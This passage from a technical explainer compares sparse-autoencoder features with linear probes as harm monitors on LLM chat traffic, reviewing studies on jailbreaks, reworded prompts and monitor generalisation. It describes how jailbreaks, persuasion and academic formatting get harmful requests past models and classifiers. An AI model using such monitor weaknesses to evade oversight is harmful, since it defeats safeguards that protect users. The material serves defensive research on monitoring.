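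In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, the study of 15 open models mentioned earlier, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) show how misleading an unmatched comparison can be. They first set each monitor's threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the models refused about 1%. At that threshold, a linear probe flagged 72% of the harmful requests that got past the model with a persuasive argument and 79% of those that got past it with a jailbreak. But it also flagged 35% of harmless prompts with misleading wording, while the models refused only 4.5% of them. The probe looked far better than the refusals mainly because it flagged far more prompts.

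The test prompts should also differ from the training prompts, because an easy test can't separate a good detector from a crude one. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation monitor in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but a TF-IDF classifier, which only weighs the words and word pairs in a prompt, also scored between 0.96 and 0.98. On reworded prompts, the TF-IDF classifier fell to 0.75 and the best linear probe at the same token position fell to about 0.81.

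Suppose the invented chat service holds back 150 of its 300 harmful requests, all with topics and jailbreak styles that don't appear in the other 150. It sets both detectors' thresholds on the same harmless traffic, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.041%. It then counts how many of the held-back requests each detector catches. These figures are illustrative.

| | Probe raises an alert | Probe raises no alert |
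|---|---|---|
| Feature raises an alert | 95 | 5 |
| Feature raises no alert | 25 | 25 |

The feature's recall is 67% (100 of 150 requests) and the probe's is 80% (120 of 150). Only the 30 requests on which they disagree help to decide between them. The probe alone caught 25 of these, and the feature alone caught 5. If the detectors were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Running both would catch 125 requests, only five more than the probe alone, and would add the feature's false alerts to the probe's.

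No published study compares a single refusal feature with a probe in exactly this way. The studies below are similar in different respects, and most report AUROC rather than recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features help a classifier recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, which is almost exactly the task of a harm alarm. They expected the features to help, because a probe on thousands of raw activations can pick up many accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer.

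Each prompt was labeled by the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it. The training and test prompts came from different sources and were disguised in different ways.

| | Training set | Unfamiliar test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark for excessive refusals and an internal chat dataset |
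| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Three role-play prompts and a machine-generated suffix | Two other published jailbreaks |
| Harmless tasks wrapped around harmful text | Counting its words, or ignoring it in a list of instructions | Repeating it in capitals, or finding synonyms for its key words |
| Number of prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The wrapped tasks make both false alarms and missed detections more likely. For example, a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction is harmless but contains all the alarming vocabulary. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set, which made the unfamiliar set even harder.

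Smith and colleagues ran the prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and took activations from layer 20. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and familiar test prompts, and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Single SAE features from Gemma Scope did much worse and could not fit even the training set. The researchers then fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data, in case the original SAEs lacked features specific to conversations. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the probe, although the best single feature from the fine-tuned SAEs came close to the probe in some cases.

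Combining features helped. According to the study's summary, classifiers using about 20 features could fit the training set, while in its detailed results five features were enough to close most of the gap with the probe. The combinations did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but transferred worse to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Part of the problem is that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent, which no choice of its features can recover. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the lost information mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. With a fine-tuned SAE, the second drop was 0.039. If these are differences in AUROC, the measure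 the study uses elsewhere, a probe on the reconstruction would rank an unfamiliar harmful prompt below a harmless one about one time in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe on the original activations.

The researchers could not say why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental patterns may also have features as clear as those for the real signal, so limiting a classifier to a few features wouldn't protect it from them. Better SAE training could add a missing concept, but no SAE will have a single clean feature for something the model doesn't represent as a single concept.

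SAE features did help the researchers find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers found other formatting differences, such as closing brackets, and removed them before running the comparison. Without these corrections, the probe would probably have learned the same shortcuts and transferred less well, so its excellent result is partly due to the SAE.

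Even this result does not establish the reliability a live alarm needs. With an AUROC of 0.999, one harmless prompt in 1,000 could still score above every harmful one, which would mean about 1,000 false alerts a day at the invented service. The study's 3,850 unfamiliar prompts would have been too few to demonstrate the required false-positive rate of 0.041% even if all of them had been harmless, because that takes about 7,300 harmless prompts.

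### Over a hundred other classification tasks

One task might be a poor match for SAEs, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from recognising sports stars to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they ranked the SAE's features by the difference in average activation between the two classes and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual form of linear probe) and a small neural network.

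They wanted to know whether a practitioner who already had the five methods would gain anything from SAE classifiers. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with the SAE classifiers added to the options. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one that does best on the test data, and crediting the method for what was partly luck. With plenty of clean data, SAE classifiers were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

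The researchers had expected this, since SAE features should add little to a probe trained on enough good data. They therefore tested four harder conditions, where they thought meaningful features might make up for the information an SAE loses.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from having them available |
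| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples in the target class | No average gain from having them available |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average advantage over logistic regression |
| Changed prompts | Eight tasks with another language, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

Scarce data and changed prompts are the conditions closest to those a live alarm would face. Operators often turn to an SAE feature because they have few harmful examples, but on average the features offered no advantage even when data was scarce. The most extreme class imbalance tested was one target example in every 20, much milder than the hypothetical service's one harmful prompt in 10,000.

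In one of the changed-prompt tasks, a single feature for the phrase "living room" separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. An alarm based on a feature like this would work well in an English-only test but miss French prompts at any threshold.

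The researchers also checked whether the classifiers failed because they relied on irrelevant features. A language model ranked eight features for each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC on changed prompts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, a small part of what the classifiers had lost. The remaining features had suitable descriptions but did not fire on the new prompts, the same failure seen in the measurements of feature sensitivity.

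Most of these tests used only the last token. A harm alarm would probably use max-pooling, so a later experiment on 60 of the tasks is more relevant here. SAE classifiers with max-pooling beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% without it. The researchers then trained a baseline probe that also uses the whole prompt and learns how much to weight each token. Against this baseline, the SAE classifiers won on only 8.7% of tasks, so over half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing a detector that uses every token with one that uses only the last.

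The study's design favours the probes in some ways. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a concept might have a cleaner feature at another layer. They also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight but not statistically significant improvement over time. Small differences between SAEs are hard to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of a standard set of tests, found that a version of this kind of probing was the most reliable measure it examined, but even that version struggled to separate variants of the same SAE design.

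### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

The best evidence for features comes from preliminary work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024 on classifying prompts about biological weapons. They trained one classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations, then tested both on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts, so the features' advantage came largely from the translation and encoding.

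In one example, a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia was written in both normal English and text-message shorthand. The raw-activation classifier gave the two versions different labels, while the feature classifier labeled both harmless.

This seems to contradict the result for "living room", where a feature failed in French, but differences between the studies could explain it. Bricken and colleagues' classifier could draw on the whole dictionary, so if a feature failed in one language, another might substitute for it. For this result they also used an SAE trained mostly on biology text, which gave it more detailed biology features. An operator who monitors one feature from a general-purpose SAE has neither advantage.

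The comparison may also have used a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each feature across the prompt, and did the same with each number in the raw activations. This makes more sense for features, where a high activation means that a concept is present somewhere, than for raw activations, where a single number has no particular meaning and a concept may raise some numbers and lower others. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly. They couldn't test it on the bioweapons prompts, which are not public, and they suggest that the task might also be one of the few on which SAE classifiers really do better. On Bricken and colleagues' one dataset written by people, raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than features.

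Their further tests suggest that the SAE missed useful information here too. A classifier trained only on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, did about as well as the classifiers trained on features or raw activations. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding the residual closed the gap. The researchers did not investigate further, but suggest that the L1 penalty in training makes SAEs understate each feature, leaving part of every feature in the residual.

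The features were most clearly useful for finding faults in the classifiers. As described earlier, the researchers used SAE features to discover that their classifiers treated academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, and they exploited this to make harmful prompts pass as harmless. They then looked for a weakness without the SAE, by reading the prompts that produced the strongest values in the raw activations with the largest weights. These prompts suggested that polite thanks might work in the same way, but adding thanks to harmful prompts changed few of the classifiers' decisions.

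They also built decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of yes-or-no tests. A simplified tree with three features did little more than check whether each of three concepts related to dangerous pathogens was present. Its logic was easy to follow, but such trees were less accurate than the ordinary classifiers. Trees built on features did better than trees built on raw activations, as one would expect if individual features have clearer meanings.

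### Does probing test what SAEs are for?

The Google DeepMind team concluded from its own results and others' that it should give less priority to fundamental SAE research, though the company later released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of the reasoning. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought there had never been much reason to expect that, and that the negative result is only weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

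Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that this experiment was only one reason for the change of direction. SAEs had failed on several other practical tasks, and researchers had found many faults in the features themselves, including absorption and low sensitivity. He also argued that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should work on tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A small gap would not have troubled him, but a large one suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor.

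Both can be right because they address different questions. Marks's argument is about what the results imply for SAEs as a scientific tool. But an operator who sets an alarm on one refusal feature has built the most restricted form of the classifier that the experiments tested. If Marks is right that even features that perfectly matched the model's concepts might not do much better than a probe, the operator has little reason to expect the feature to detect better than a probe would.

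Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features related to gender, and needed no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. He sees this as the main promise of interpretability, since in some situations nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted cue. However, he acknowledged a later finding that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which made the demonstration less impressive than it had seemed.

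### The model's own refusals as a rival

The model already refuses some requests without a separate detector, so those refusals are the baseline for a refusal alarm. Mishra and colleagues measured how much activation monitors add to them. They reworded existing requests to make harmful ones look more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. The 1,712 harmful prompts included misspellings and slang, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks. The 536 harmless prompts had either a jailbreak-style wrapper or a few violent-sounding words, such as a plan to "assassinate" procrastination.

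For each model, every monitor's threshold was set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each detector then caught, as the median over the 15 models.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | The reply | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the user's text | 22.5% |
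| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the user's text | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations at the end of the user's text | 36.0% |
| Latent Guard, moved | Activations just before the reply | 43.9% |
| TF-IDF classifier | The prompt's words | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on a sentence embedding | A numerical summary of the prompt from a separate model | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The prompt | 39.5% |

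Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a harm detector, from their harmfulness direction. In their tests it matched or beat Llama Guard 3, but here Llama Guard 3 caught more in every model. When applied at the end of the user's text, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and more in none. The linear probe, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, performed about as well as the refusals, as did a classifier without access to the model's activations. The neural network had a higher median, but it did clearly better than the refusals in only two models and clearly worse in two others.

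Llama Guard 3, which doesn't read the model's activations, clearly beat the refusals in nine models and clearly lost to them in two. The only activation monitors that clearly beat the refusals were some of those at the last template token before the reply, and Mishra and colleagues argue that these were reading the model's decision to refuse. Their evidence comes from prompts that one model refused and another didn't. A monitor that measures the harmfulness of the request should rank these prompts similarly on both models, whichever one refused, while the scores of a monitor that measures the decision should follow each model's own refusals. The researchers turned this into a statistic that is zero for any score that doesn't depend on the model, and about 0.49 for a model's own probability of beginning its reply with a refusal. For Latent Guard it was 0.05 at the end of the user's text and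 0.42 just before the reply. Of the 38 combinations of method, training data and position they tested, every one that clearly beat the refusals scored at least 0.25.

A monitor that reads the decision can still catch more harmful requests than the refusals do, because it also detects when the model came close to refusing. Some of the gain was an artefact of counting refusals by searching for set phrases. Another language model judged 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, watered-down or refusals worded differently. Such a monitor can't catch a request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

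The models typically refused only about 5% of the 750 harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments. In three models examined more closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 requests got past the model, both versions of Latent Guard, and Llama Guard 3. Adding more detectors of the same type would have caught few of them.

The 38 combinations used class averages, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions, but no SAE features. But a refusal feature that researchers find by looking at refusals, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may well behave like the monitors that read the model's decision, and a harm feature may well behave like the monitors at the end of the user's text. An operator with a second model can check this with the same method. A simpler check is to compare the feature's alerts with the model's refusals. If the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts that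 raised alerts, the alarm adds little protection.

The study has limits that matter for a live alarm. Its median false-positive rate of 4.5% would give the invented service about 45,000 false alerts a day, and the detectors could rank differently at a false-positive rate a hundred times lower. The study also did not test max-pooling. Its results depended considerably on the choice of harmless prompts. With the threshold set only on harmless prompts that contained violent-sounding words, the linear probe's detection rate for harmful prompts was about 47 percentage points higher than that of the refusals. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrappers.

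The results also don't fit easily with the near-perfect probe at Google DeepMind. On the reworded prompts, the best linear probes at the end of the user's text had an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.999 for the DeepMind probe. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues had already included jailbreaks and harmless tasks with harmful text in their training set, so their unfamiliar prompts used new tricks of a familiar kind. Over 40% of the harmful prompts in the later study relied on persuasion instead. A linear probe is the better starting point for an alarm, but its AUROC on one set of unfamiliar prompts is a poor predictor of its AUROC on another.

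The study also included a much stronger detector, a commercial model called Jev that compares each prompt with a written definition of harm and returns a probability. At the same false-positive rate, Jev caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts, a larger share than any of the 15 models refused. It needs a separate paid call for each prompt, and its developer has published neither its size nor its training data. An activation monitor that takes little compute could select which prompts to send to such a model, as in the two-stage systems described earlier.

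### When an SAE feature is the better choice

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported using SAE features offline, to inspect datasets and find out what a classifier had learned. For detection on live traffic, both companies have described probes. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this difference explains why some studies of SAEs report success and others failure.

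A feature has an advantage over a probe when an operator has no labelled harmful examples, because a probe can't be trained without them. For example, a news story might prompt users of the invented service to ask about a kind of poison that its staff have never had to consider. The SAE may already have a feature whose strongest examples concern that poison. The operator can set a threshold on harmless traffic the same day, because controlling the false-positive rate needs no harmful examples. Nobody would know the alarm's recall, so it should only log prompts or pass them to people or a stronger classifier. For the same reason, the service shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the requests have stopped. Once staff have confirmed some harmful prompts among the alerts, they can train a probe. They would also need examples from other sources, since a probe trained only on the feature's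 own alerts may miss the same prompts that the feature misses.

An SAE feature may also have an advantage over a probe when labels are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, and the result differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature was right more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels, because the feature had not been trained on them. On the whole set, however, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate, and SAE classifiers had no average advantage in tests with deliberately flipped labels. An operator whose harm labels come from a careless automatic process might use a feature to find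 the mistakes, then correct the labels and train a probe on them.

Features can also show a reviewer what led to an alert, even if the alarm itself is a probe. The SAE writes an activation vector as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$, plus a constant vector $b_{dec}$ and a reconstruction error $e$. The probe's total before it becomes a probability therefore splits into parts:

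$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot b_{dec} + b \;+\; w \cdot e.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. Suppose a prompt's total is 4.0, with 2.1 from a feature for toxins, 0.9 from one for role-play, 0.5 from all other features, −1.0 from the constants and 1.5 from the reconstruction error. A reviewer can see that the probe responded mainly to toxins and partly to role-play, and might then check whether crime writers are causing false alerts. The contribution from the reconstruction error has no explanation. Bricken and colleagues' residuals classified prompts about as well as the features did, so this contribution could be large in practice, and an operator should display it beside the named features.

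This arrangement also takes little compute. For the Qwen3 model described at the start, computing all 65,536 encoder scores takes about 268 million multiplications per token, while a probe takes 4,096. A TopK feature alarm needs all those scores at every token of every prompt. If a probe raises the alerts instead, the SAE has to run only on the few hundred prompts that staff will read.

The same tools can improve the probe before deployment. The operator can list the features that differ most between the harmful and harmless training examples and read some of the texts that activate each one. A feature for question marks or academic formatting near the top of the list means the data need correcting. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a probe can reveal some of these faults without an SAE if someone runs it over millions of tokens of ordinary text and reads the highest-scoring passages.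 In one dataset of human and machine-written text, both methods revealed that the machine-written examples usually ended in a full stop. But a probe's single score mixes all the cues it has learned, whereas separate features can also expose the second or third most important shortcut.
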